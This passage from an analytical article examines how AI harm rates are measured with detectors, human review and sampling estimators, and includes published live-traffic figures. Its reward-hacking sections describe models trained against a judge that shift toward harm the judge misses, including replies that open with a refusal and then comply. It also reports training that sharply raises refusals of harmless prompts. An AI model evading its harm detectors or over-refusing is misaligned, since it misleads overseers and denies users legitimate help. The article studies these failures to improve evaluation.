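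Detoxification also made the model worse at handling text by and about minority groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this with *loss*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for text about actresses than for text about male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in English closer to white speakers' usage. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same kind of damage and traced it to detoxification methods that treat African-American English and mentions of minority identities as toxic. A harm function based on toxicity doesn't measure this damage.

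Filtering a model's outputs can also cause such damage with little change in loss. If every text has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of passing the filter, the loss per token (a word or part of a word) on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. A filter that discarded nine in ten passages about actresses would therefore add at most 0.046 to the loss on 50-token passages, which starts at about 3.4.

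### When the target score is also the result

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* reports a much larger fall in flagged replies, but measures it only with the detector it optimises. The method leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the prompt's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Let $\Phi(X)$ be the highest Moderation API category score of the reply when the embeddings are $X$. The method adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings, generates a reply for each noisy version, and estimates which direction raises the score:

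$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Here $\mu$ sets the size of the noise, and $N$ is 8. The method then moves the embeddings in the opposite direction and repeats this up to ten times, stopping early if the score drops below 0.1.

Out of 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, the number that drew flagged replies fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 165 to 0 for Qwen3 14B, and to 0 for two other models. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, it fell from 278 to 59. The API's score is the search's target and stopping rule, and also the reported outcome. Because the search stops only when the score is below 0.1, it produces an unflagged reply whenever it succeeds, whether or not the reply is harmless. The paper reports no check by a second detector or by people.

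The comparison with other defences has the same weakness. On the same prompts, Llama gave 85 flagged replies with the best of three alternative defences, but none of the three could use the score on which the defences were compared.

Much of the reduction may still be real. The four successful models needed only about one or two steps on average, so they had little opportunity to learn an elaborate way to evade the detector, and all of them had already learned to refuse harmful requests. But according to the paper, a refusal also gets a high score if it repeats the harmful request. Some of the 218 flagged replies may therefore have been refusals that quoted the request, and the optimisation may only have removed the quotation. Reviewers could settle this by comparing the replies to those 218 prompts from before and after optimisation.

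### Training against one judge and checking with others

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B against Jev, a commercial judge that returns only the probability that a reply is harmful. Each model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. As a check, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b also judged the replies but had no influence on the reward.

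Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, and raised no confident false alarms. A model could therefore exploit Jev's errors only by writing harmful replies that Jev passes. Lee, Moon and colleagues tracked such confident misses as a share of the remaining harmful replies and as a share of all replies to harmful prompts.

By Qwen3Guard's labels, confident misses fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful prompts. But in most runs they made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training removed the harm Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. Total harm fell by Qwen3Guard's labels, but Jev's sensitivity fell too, so a correction based on its error rates from before training would have overstated the improvement.

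A small change in the reward reversed the result. When replies that Jev scored below 0.5 received a reward of 1 and all others received 0, confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. Meanwhile, the success rate of HarmBench's harmful requests fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have approved the model.

The results also depended on the choice of second detector. In two further runs, Lee, Moon and colleagues replaced Jev with the guard model WildGuard. The amount of missed harm did not change when measured with Qwen3Guard, but it rose in both runs when measured with gpt-oss, significantly in one of them (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the replies behind this rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe.

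Two human annotators read 200 replies from the end of two Llama runs. Of the replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial, the final human verdict was "harmful" for only 13.3%. Qwen3Guard therefore greatly overstated how much harm Jev was missing. But the annotators barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.21), and they read no replies from early in training. The evidence for the fall from 1.48% to 0.54% therefore comes from Qwen3Guard, and the annotators rejected most of the Qwen3Guard labels they checked in this group.

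### Telling a real reduction from reward hacking

A developer could reply that training against a detector is supposed to lower the detector's scores, and that the easiest way for a model to lower them is often to stop being harmful. The human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues support this, as does *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), which fine-tuned models using only a guard model's feedback. After the fine-tuning, a separate language-model judge measured less harm for every model and every type of prompt.

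Harm can also fall because a model refuses too much. The smallest model in *Don't Walk the Line* ended up refusing almost everything. Training against Jev raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. The reduction in harmful instructions is real, but a harm function that scores every refusal as 0 does not count the refusal of harmless prompts against the model.

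The most direct way to distinguish a real reduction in harm from reward hacking is to have people review unflagged replies from before and after training, without telling them which are which. In the invented example, 10 of the 910 unflagged replies, or about 1%, were harmful before training. Afterwards the share is 1%, 4% or 10%, depending on the row, although the flag rate is zero in all three. If the share rises, at least some of the model's harm has shifted to forms the detector misses.

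Human review takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.48% to 0.54%, reviewers would need to read about 1,800 replies from each period. A second detector takes less effort and can be used on the most suspicious cases. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that handle images and text, used a judge that was not used in training. One of its measures counts reward hacking only among outputs whose training score had improved. If many of those outputs are bad, the training score is rewarding the wrong behavior.

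But a second detector may miss the same cases as the first. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses, compared with about 3 expected if their errors were independent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the 10 confidently passed replies that the human audit labelled harmful.

### When the detector is also the filter

Using the detector as a filter creates a similar problem, even if the model was never trained against it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 harmful replies, and a detector with a sensitivity of 80% blocks 800 of them. Users receive the other 200. If the developer then measures harm by running the same detector at the same threshold on the delivered replies, it flags none, because the filter has already removed everything it would flag, and the developer reports zero harm.

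The usual correction for detector errors can't recover the 200, because the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate are both zero on the delivered replies. The flag rate is therefore zero no matter how many of those replies are harmful.

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) uses one classifier both to block content and to evaluate the system, and acknowledges that any blind spot in the classifier would affect both the filter and the metrics. Welbl and colleagues filtered with one classifier and evaluated with another, Perspective. Using separate classifiers reduces this problem, but these two probably shared some errors because both were trained on people's toxicity labels for online comments.

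A second detector with 80% sensitivity would flag 160 of the 200 delivered replies if its errors were independent of the first one's. Dividing 160 by 0.8 would then give the right total. If it caught only half of them because the two detectors had similar blind spots, it would flag 100, and the same correction would give 125. (Both figures leave out false alarms.)

Developers therefore need either separate tools for enforcement and measurement, as Pinterest has, or human review of a random sample of delivered replies. The sample has to include replies with low scores, because any harmful reply that got past the filter scored low.

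### A bound on harm when someone games the metric

With some extra structure, a score can limit how much harm is present even if someone tries to game it. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider a regulator that audits a platform's recommendations. The platform can lower its average detector score by showing the same harmful content in a version the detector underrates, such as a paraphrase or a copy with a different caption.

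Their solution is to publish groups of equivalent versions in advance and give every item the highest score in its group. Swapping one version for another then changes nothing. If $M$ is the average of these group scores over what the platform shows, the true harmful share $H^*$ satisfies

$$H^* \le \frac{M}{\hat\alpha} + \Delta$$

The coverage factor $\hat\alpha$ describes how well the detector recognises the harmful group it handles worst. To find it, the auditor takes the highest score in each group labelled harmful, then picks the lowest of these. The disagreement term $\Delta$ is the share of exposure that goes to items whose true status differs from their group's label.

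This holds because every item in a group labelled harmful has a group score of at least $\hat\alpha$, so those groups make up at most $M/\hat\alpha$ of what the platform shows. Any harmful item outside those groups has the wrong label and is already included in $\Delta$.

With an average group score of 0.20, a coverage factor of 0.85 and no labelling errors, at most 23.5% of exposure can be harmful. With a coverage factor of 0.10, the bound is 200%, which is uninformative because the share cannot exceed 100%. One harmful group that the detector barely recognises in any version can therefore make the bound useless for all the other groups. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such groups separately as uncertified.

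The disagreement term $\Delta$ can be as high as 1 even if annotators are right about 95% of items, because a platform could direct all its traffic to the mislabelled 5%. The auditor therefore can't just set $\Delta$ to 0.05, and has to check every item or establish a limit on the error rate that holds for each one.

The bound doesn't hold for raw detector scores. In one of Burnat and Davidson's invented catalogues, a platform that maximised engagement met a limit of 0.10 on the average raw score while showing only harmful content. With the same limit on group scores, it showed no harmful content. All their tests used synthetic scores, so they don't show how high the coverage factor would be on a real platform.

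The bound is most useful for a fixed catalogue with good coverage and carefully checked labels. A chatbot keeps writing new text, and training can lead it to harmful wordings that nobody has put in a group. Even with a complete list, the bound would be loose for rare harms, because the scores of harmless replies also count towards $M$. For example, if the true rate were 0.1%, the average group score 0.01 and the coverage factor 0.85, the bound would be about 1.2%, twelve times the true rate.

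## Sampling studies that correct detector counts with reviewed outputs

If people review some of a model's outputs, a developer can combine their verdicts with the detector's scores to estimate how much harm the reviewers would find if they read everything. This works even with a poor detector, as long as the developer picks the outputs for review at random and knows each one's chance of being picked. This estimate of audited harm reflects the reviewers' mistakes but not the detector's.

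### Weighting the reviewed outputs

Suppose a detector sorts a million outputs into 10,000 with high scores and 990,000 with low ones. Reviewers read 500 random outputs from each group. They find 200 violations among the high-scoring outputs and 1 among the low-scoring ones.

Each reviewed high-scoring output represents 20 outputs (10,000 / 500), and each reviewed low-scoring one represents 1,980. The estimated number of violations is

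$$200 \times 20 + 1 \times 1{,}980 = 4{,}000 + 1{,}980 = 5{,}980$$

or about 0.6% of the million. This method is called *inverse-probability weighting*. If output $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample and reviewers rate its harm as $h_i$, the estimate of expected harm over all $N$ outputs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{reviewed}} \frac{h_i}{\pi_i}$$

If the sampling were repeated many times, output $i$ would contribute $h_i/\pi_i$ in a share $\pi_i$ of the samples and nothing in the rest, so its average contribution is $h_i$. The estimate is therefore *unbiased* (right on average) whatever the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, so the developer doesn't need to assume that those rates are the same as last month.

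A single sample can still give an estimate that is far off. The estimate would have been 4,000 if the reviewers had found no violations in the low-scoring group, and 7,960 if they had found two. At 95% confidence, one violation in 500 is consistent with about 50 to 11,000 violations among the low-scoring outputs. The 95% margin for the high-scoring group is only about 430 either way.

Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on outputs that the detector scores low. The standard formula for dividing a sample between groups assigns about 900 of the 1,000 reviews to the low-scoring group, which would reduce the standard error by about a fifth. Moderation teams have good reason to do the opposite, because they read flagged outputs to find things to remove. But if nobody reads the low-scoring outputs, the estimate stays near 4,000 no matter how many violations those outputs contain.

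### Correcting the detector's average

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, takes the detector's average as a first guess and uses reviews to correct it:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (H_j - S_j)$$

The first term is the mean of the detector's verdicts over all $N$ outputs. The second is the mean of the reviewer's verdict $H$ minus the detector's verdict $S$ on $n$ randomly chosen outputs. If the detector overstates harm by 0.98 percentage points on average, the second term will be about −0.98 points. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't require separate estimates of the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

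Take the detector from earlier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which flags 1.08% of conversations when 0.1% are harmful. It disagrees with reviewers on about 1% of conversations, so the standard deviation of $H - S$ is about 0.10. With 5,000 random reviews, the 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{5{,}000}} \approx 0.0028$$

or 0.28 percentage points. An estimate of 0.1% would then have an interval from about −0.18% to 0.38%, which is too wide to be useful for such a rare harm.

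The developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the detector and counting the harmful conversations among the 5,000. There would be about five, along with about 50 false alarms. Prediction-powered inference estimates how many false alarms to subtract, and their number varies more from sample to sample than the number of harmful conversations does. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the detector's verdicts by a weight chosen to minimise the error. Here the best weight is about 0.07, roughly the share of flags that are correct, so the detector contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

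| Use of the 5,000 reviews | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference, detector at full weight | 0.28 |
| Plain count of harmful conversations | 0.09 |
| Prediction-powered inference, detector at the best weight | 0.085 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, best split | 0.05 |

For rare harm, then, the detector is more useful for choosing which conversations people review than for adjusting the average afterwards. Even the last margin is optimistic, because about 4,160 of the reviews would go to unflagged conversations, and reviewers would find, on average, fewer than one harmful conversation among them. Each one they found would add about 240 to the estimated number per million.

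Prediction-powered inference works much better when harm is common. If a model complies with 30% of a set of harmful requests, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, the detector disagrees with reviewers on only 6.5% of replies. The developer then needs less than a third as many reviews as a plain count would. The method therefore suits tests on difficult prompts better than ordinary traffic.

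### Pinterest's daily sample

The most detailed account of score-guided sampling in production comes from social media. In the daily sample that Dobi and colleagues draw at Pinterest, each post $j$ gets a sampling weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views and $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models. The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that every viewed post can enter the sample, and posts without a score get a typical value, such as the day's median. Pinterest sets $\nu$ and $\gamma$ to 1, so a post's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views times its score.

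The estimator then divides by the selection probability, as in the invented example. If two posts have the same number of views and scores of 0.5 and 0.01, the first is about 50 times as likely to be sampled, but has about a fiftieth of the weight in the estimate. Because the risk score determines only which posts the labeller sees, a worse score widens the confidence intervals but leaves the estimate unbiased. When Pinterest updates the risk model, the team runs the old and new versions and checks that their estimates agree.

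Dobi and colleagues report that, over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, the share of violating posts was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as large in the score-guided samples as in samples weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week's average to the next. More labels wouldn't always help, because in many policy areas ambiguous posts and changes in topic cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does. A few violating posts with low scores can also shift a day's estimate substantially, as the single low-scoring violation did in the invented example.

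These results show that the sampling is efficient, but outsiders can't check how accurate the estimates are, because Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential. The public demonstration uses 300,000 simulated posts, of which 0.5% violate a policy.

A more important limit is that a language model labels the posts. This cut Pinterest's labelling costs more than tenfold, but the weighting corrects only for how posts entered the sample, not for wrong labels. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected share of views that the model labels as violating. Their rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the model's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that threshold is 0.01%, and verifying a rate that low again takes about 30,000 harmless examples.

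### Checking the labelling model against people

Before Pinterest launches a metric, policy specialists label a reference set, and the language model must meet a minimum standard on it. The team also compares the model's prevalence estimates with those from majority votes of three human labellers. After launch, people check a random subset of each day's sample. If the metric suddenly moves, the model relabels the same posts and experts examine those that most influence the estimate.

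Dobi and colleagues report that, on the specialists' reference sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human agents' accuracy and its F1 score was within about 0.5% of theirs, in relative terms. These agents were not the specialists. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) tested several labellers on adult content and found that language models performed about as well as a single non-expert and worse than specialists.

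The reference set for adult content has roughly equal numbers of violating and harmless posts. Tian and colleagues deliberately add posts unlike those already in the set, so that the specialists spend their time on kinds of content it doesn't yet cover. This is a sensible way to compare labellers, but it doesn't measure the false-positive rate on ordinary posts. For that, Pinterest relies on checks of posts from the daily sample.

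### Score buckets for A/B tests

An A/B test shows two versions of a product to random groups of users. Pinterest runs hundreds at once, and labelling a new sample for each version would be slow and expensive. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, describe a method that labels one sample and reuses it. They divide a model's scores into ten equal ranges, or buckets, and use language-model labels to estimate the share of views in each bucket that go to the target category. For each version of the product, they then need only the share of views in each bucket:

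$$\hat{P}(\text{version}) = \sum_{b} c_b(\text{version}) \times \hat{P}_b$$

Here $c_b$ is the version's share of views in bucket $b$, and $\hat{P}_b$ is the bucket's estimated prevalence. Suppose there are two buckets, and 1% of views in the low bucket and 30% of views in the high bucket go to the target category. A version with 10% of its views in the high bucket has a prevalence of 3.9%. If a product change reduces that share to 5%, the estimate falls to 2.45% without any new labels.

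The calibration sample has to contain enough high-scoring posts. When Xu and colleagues sampled by views alone, about 80% of the sample fell into the lowest score bucket, and only about 2% fell into each bucket above 0.3. Multiplying the sampling weights by the score raised every bucket's share to at least about 7%.

They compared the buckets with fresh language-model labels in two experiments. Experiment A removed posts that scored above a cut-off for one of two target categories. Experiment B only changed a menu icon, so it should have had no effect. The table gives the prevalence in the control group, followed by the prevalence in the group that got the change:

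| | Language-model labels | Score buckets |
|---|---|---|
| A, first category | 3.61% → 2.91% | 3.81% → 2.78% |
| A, second category | 1.32% → 1.01% | 1.36% → 0.87% |
| B, first category | 3.44% → 3.31% | 3.39% → 3.40% |
| B, second category | 1.32% → 1.40% | 1.39% → 1.35% |

Xu and colleagues altered the published numbers for confidentiality, so the numbers illustrate the comparison more than they measure its accuracy. Most of their example categories, such as recipes and gardening, are not harms.

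Taken at face value, the bucket estimates correctly showed no significant effect in Experiment B. In Experiment A, they showed the correct direction but overstated the reductions by about half (1.03 points instead of 0.70, and 0.49 instead of 0.31). Xu and colleagues describe the two methods as closely aligned and say that all the bucket estimates fall within the 95% intervals from the labels, but one estimate, 0.87%, is below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%.

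The overstatement may have arisen because the filter and the buckets used the same score. When the filter removes high-scoring posts, the bucket method assumes that their replacements are typical low-scoring posts. If the replacements belong to the target category more often than typical low-scoring posts do, perhaps because they come from the same accounts as the removed posts, the method undercounts the category. Xu and colleagues warn that measuring prevalence with the signals used for enforcement risks "grading our own homework". The method depends on a stable calibration curve, one of the two assumptions in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, and an intervention that acts on the score may well change that curve. Sharing bucket estimates between two versions of a product carries a similar risk to sharing one set of error rates between two models, which produced false rankings in the exam questions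 that Fiedler studied.

The buckets can detect small changes. In Experiment C, which targeted a small subcategory, fresh labels gave 3.83% and 3.67%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The bucket estimate was consistently lower for the changed version each day, by an average of 0.16 percentage points, and a test on the daily differences was highly significant. That test is good evidence that views moved towards lower-scoring posts. But it holds the prevalence in each bucket fixed, so the size of the fall in the target category still depends on the calibration. In this experiment, the fresh labels happened to give the same difference of 0.16 points.

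### Applying the methods to language models

Score-guided sampling should be simpler for chatbots than for social media, because a reply usually has one reader and doesn't need weighting by views. Researchers often review a sample of replies to show that their grader is reliable, then report the grader's counts. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), for example, a person labelled 185 replies without seeing the verdicts of the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The person and the grader agreed well on which replies were unsafe (a kappa of 0.86), and the paper reports the grader's labels throughout. The researchers could also have used the human labels to correct the unsafe rate, with weights to adjust for the extra unsafe replies in the sample.

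In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use human labels to calculate the result. They aim to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit $\alpha$, with at most about a 5% chance of certifying a model that exceeds the limit. They need a small set of replies labelled by people and a much larger set labelled only by a language-model judge.

Suppose the limit is 25%, and people have labelled 100 replies, of which 20 are unsafe. The judge flags 18 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 safe ones, so its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 10%. A model exactly at the limit would have a flag rate of

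$$0.10 + (0.90 - 0.10) \times 0.25 = 0.30$$

The method then lowers this cut-off to allow for sampling error in the flag rate and in the judge's estimated error rates. If the judge labels 10,000 replies, the allowance is about 5 percentage points, and the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than 25% of them. A 25% flag rate corresponds to a true failure rate of about 18.7%. An ordinary test using only the 100 human labels would require an observed failure rate below about 17.9%, so the 10,000 judge labels raise the failure rate at which a model can pass by less than one percentage point. Nearly all of the allowance comes from having only 100 human labels, so adding more judge labels would barely reduce it.

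Feng and colleagues also derive when the judge helps at all. With sensitivity $s$, false-positive rate $f$ and true failure rate $R$, their test is better than using the human labels alone only if

$$(s - f)^2 > \frac{\alpha^2\, \dfrac{s(1-s)}{R} + (1-\alpha)^2\, \dfrac{f(1-f)}{1-R}}{R(1-R)}$$

For a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the left-hand side is 0.62. If the limit is 25% and the true rate is 20%, the right-hand side is 0.36, which is lower, so the detector helps. If the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.05%, the right-hand side is about 20, and the developer would be better off without the detector. Prediction-powered inference had the same weakness when harm was rare.

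Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and replies from Alpaca 7B, an older chatbot, with two Llama models judging the replies. The method kept wrongful certifications to about 5%. With a good judge, it also approved more of the acceptable models than a test on human labels alone. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better still, but Feng and colleagues prefer their own method because it shows how the judge errs. They note that their approximations may become inaccurate when failures are rare, and they leave open what to do when the human labellers disagree with each other.

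### Setting a cut-off from human ratings

A developer can also use reviewed outputs to decide which replies to let through. Conformal Tail Risk Control, the method of Chen and colleagues, sets a cut-off on a machine's toxicity scores so that the worst human ratings stay below a limit on average. It has five steps:

1. For each prompt in a calibration sample, the model writes several candidate replies. A detector scores all of them, and people rate all of them.
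2. For each possible cut-off $\lambda$, the developer keeps the replies that score below $\lambda$ and records the worst human rating among them. If no reply is left, the model declines to answer and the rating is 0.
3. The developer averages the highest of these ratings across prompts. With a tail of 10% and 1,000 prompts, this is the mean of the 100 worst.
4. The developer adds a margin for sampling error and chooses the highest cut-off at which the total is still within the limit, as it must also be at every lower cut-off.
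5. In use, the model keeps writing replies to a prompt until one scores below the cut-off.

Raising the cut-off can only add replies, so the worst rating for a prompt never falls as $\lambda$ rises. This is why the developer can search for a single cut-off. If $R(\hat\lambda)$ is the tail average at the chosen cut-off, $\alpha$ is the limit and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, the guarantee is

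$$P\bigl(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

in the limit of a large calibration sample. Chen and colleagues also tested two stricter margins that hold for samples of any size, but these are more cautious than necessary and make the model discard more replies.

The guarantee doesn't require the detector to be accurate. If its scores are only weakly related to the human ratings, the cut-off has to be low, and the model must generate many replies before one passes. The method also avoids the problem of using one detector as both filter and measure, because human ratings determine how bad the accepted replies are.

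The guarantee requires the prompts in use to come from the same population as the calibration prompts, so a new group of users could invalidate it. The detector must not have learned from the calibration data, and the ratings must have upper and lower bounds. The proof also assumes that ratings vary continuously, which isn't strictly true of a five-point scale or of a batch of refusals that all count as 0.

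The limit on the tail average may also allow more harm than it seems to. The strictest setting in the experiments kept the average of the worst 10% of ratings below 0.15. If every reply were rated either 0 or 1, with 1 the worst, that setting would allow up to about 1.5% of all replies to be rated 1. Keeping such replies to 0.1% would require a limit of 0.01, and at that rate a calibration sample of 6,000 prompts would produce only about six of them.

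Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts known to elicit toxic text, with up to 32 replies per prompt from Llama 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cut-off and the rest to check it. The tail average stayed below the limit in all their settings, and the model needed fewer attempts when the machine scores agreed more closely with the "human" ratings.

However, the original Detoxify model rated these replies in place of people, and versions that the researchers had retrained on skewed samples served as the detector. The experiment shows that the method can control one model's scores with another's, even when the two correlate only moderately (between 0.57 and 0.78). It doesn't test how well the method works when raters disagree, or when every version of Detoxify scores a harmful reply as harmless. A test with people would be expensive, since rating every candidate reply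 to the 6,000 calibration prompts could take up to 192,000 ratings, even with one rater per reply.

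## Harm rates that AI companies measured in live traffic

AI companies constantly run detectors on real conversations but seldom publish the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have published four measurements with enough detail to examine. None of the four rates was corrected by human review of randomly chosen conversations, the method that works even with a poor detector. People reviewed something in most of these cases, but often not what the headline rate measures.

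### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency or of an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot:

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
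| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

News reports converted the percentages into numbers of users, as in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The rows can't be added to get the share of users with at least one kind of sign, because OpenAI notes that one person can appear in several of them. That share could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

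These figures measure the state of the users, not harm done by the model. A suicidal person counts the same whether the reply is kind and sensible or terrible. The share of such users could even rise because people in distress came to trust ChatGPT more.

Estimating harm also requires knowing how often the replies in these conversations were bad. OpenAI reports only how much that rate changed. After an update to GPT-5, replies that fell short of the company's guidelines became about 65% less common in conversations about suicide. The published figures are consistent with very different amounts of harm. If 10% of replies in these conversations fell short before the update, 3.5% did afterwards. With 0.05% of messages showing suicidal signs, that would mean about 18 bad replies per million messages. If only 1% fell short before, there would be fewer than two per million.

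OpenAI also doesn't publish the detector's precision or sensitivity, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 1.2 million people were false positives or how many others the detector missed. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. It warns that small differences in method can change the numbers a lot and that its estimates may change as the method matures.

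### What the clinicians reviewed

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. In the reviews OpenAI describes, psychiatrists and psychologists read over 1,800 model replies and judged whether each was desirable. They did not check whether the detector had correctly identified a suicidal user, so their verdicts don't validate any of the user or message shares above.

The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time when they rated the replies, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. How far this exceeds chance depends on the share of replies they rated undesirable, which isn't in the announcement. If each clinician rated half of the replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rated only a fifth undesirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be between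 0.09 and 0.28.

The clinicians also found smaller improvements than the other measurements did. The table shows the estimated reduction in replies that fell short:

| Subject | Live traffic, compared with GPT-5 from August | Difficult test conversations, automatic grading, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Difficult conversations, clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
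| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

(The middle column follows from the compliance rates that OpenAI published. For psychosis and mania, for example, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%.)

The columns use different conversations, and the last one uses a different, older model, so the gaps between them don't prove that the automatic grader was too generous. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the test conversations in the middle column aren't representative of live traffic. The difficult prompts in OpenAI's later system cards aren't either.

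Disagreement between clinicians could make an improvement look smaller. If each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, they would agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of bad replies then halved from 40% to 20%, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of about a third rather than half. This calculation assumes that the disagreement is random error. If the clinicians instead differ about what good care is, such as whether every reply should mention a crisis line, there is no single true reduction to measure.

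### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for these distortions.

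The severity scale has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. For actions, "severe" means the user leaves many decisions in different parts of life to Claude.

Sharma and colleagues applied the scale to 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. When it rated the potential for distortion as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and came back to say "it wasn't me".

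| What Opus 4.5 found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions the user regretted or that went against their values | 0.018% |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% |

The two middle rows are unusual among published harm rates because they are meant to measure what happened to the user, not just what the model wrote. In some of these conversations, people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The rates still come from a detector run on transcripts, and it can find only consequences that the user mentions in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably a lower bound. This is reasonable if false alarms are rare, but a false alarm in one of every 2,000 conversations would be enough to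 produce the whole 0.048%.

User ratings don't help find the missing cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which the user's beliefs had apparently become distorted also got more, and most of those users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

The human check of the severity ratings was lenient, finding that over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a person's rating. On a four-level scale, a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The headline rate depends on distinguishing "moderate" from "severe", but a rating that confuses the two is still within one level.

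The measured rate of severe cases depends on where the line between moderate and severe is drawn. Sharma and colleagues summarised 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. If these came from the same 1.5 million conversations, they make up about 0.48%, so a headline rate that included moderate cases would be about six times the severe rate of 0.076%. About 1,140 of the 7,200 would be severe and 6,060 moderate. If one in ten of the moderate conversations should have been rated severe, the severe rate would rise by about half, to 0.116%. The initial screening matters less, because it kept almost 90% of the conversations that people considered moderate or severe on any of the scales.

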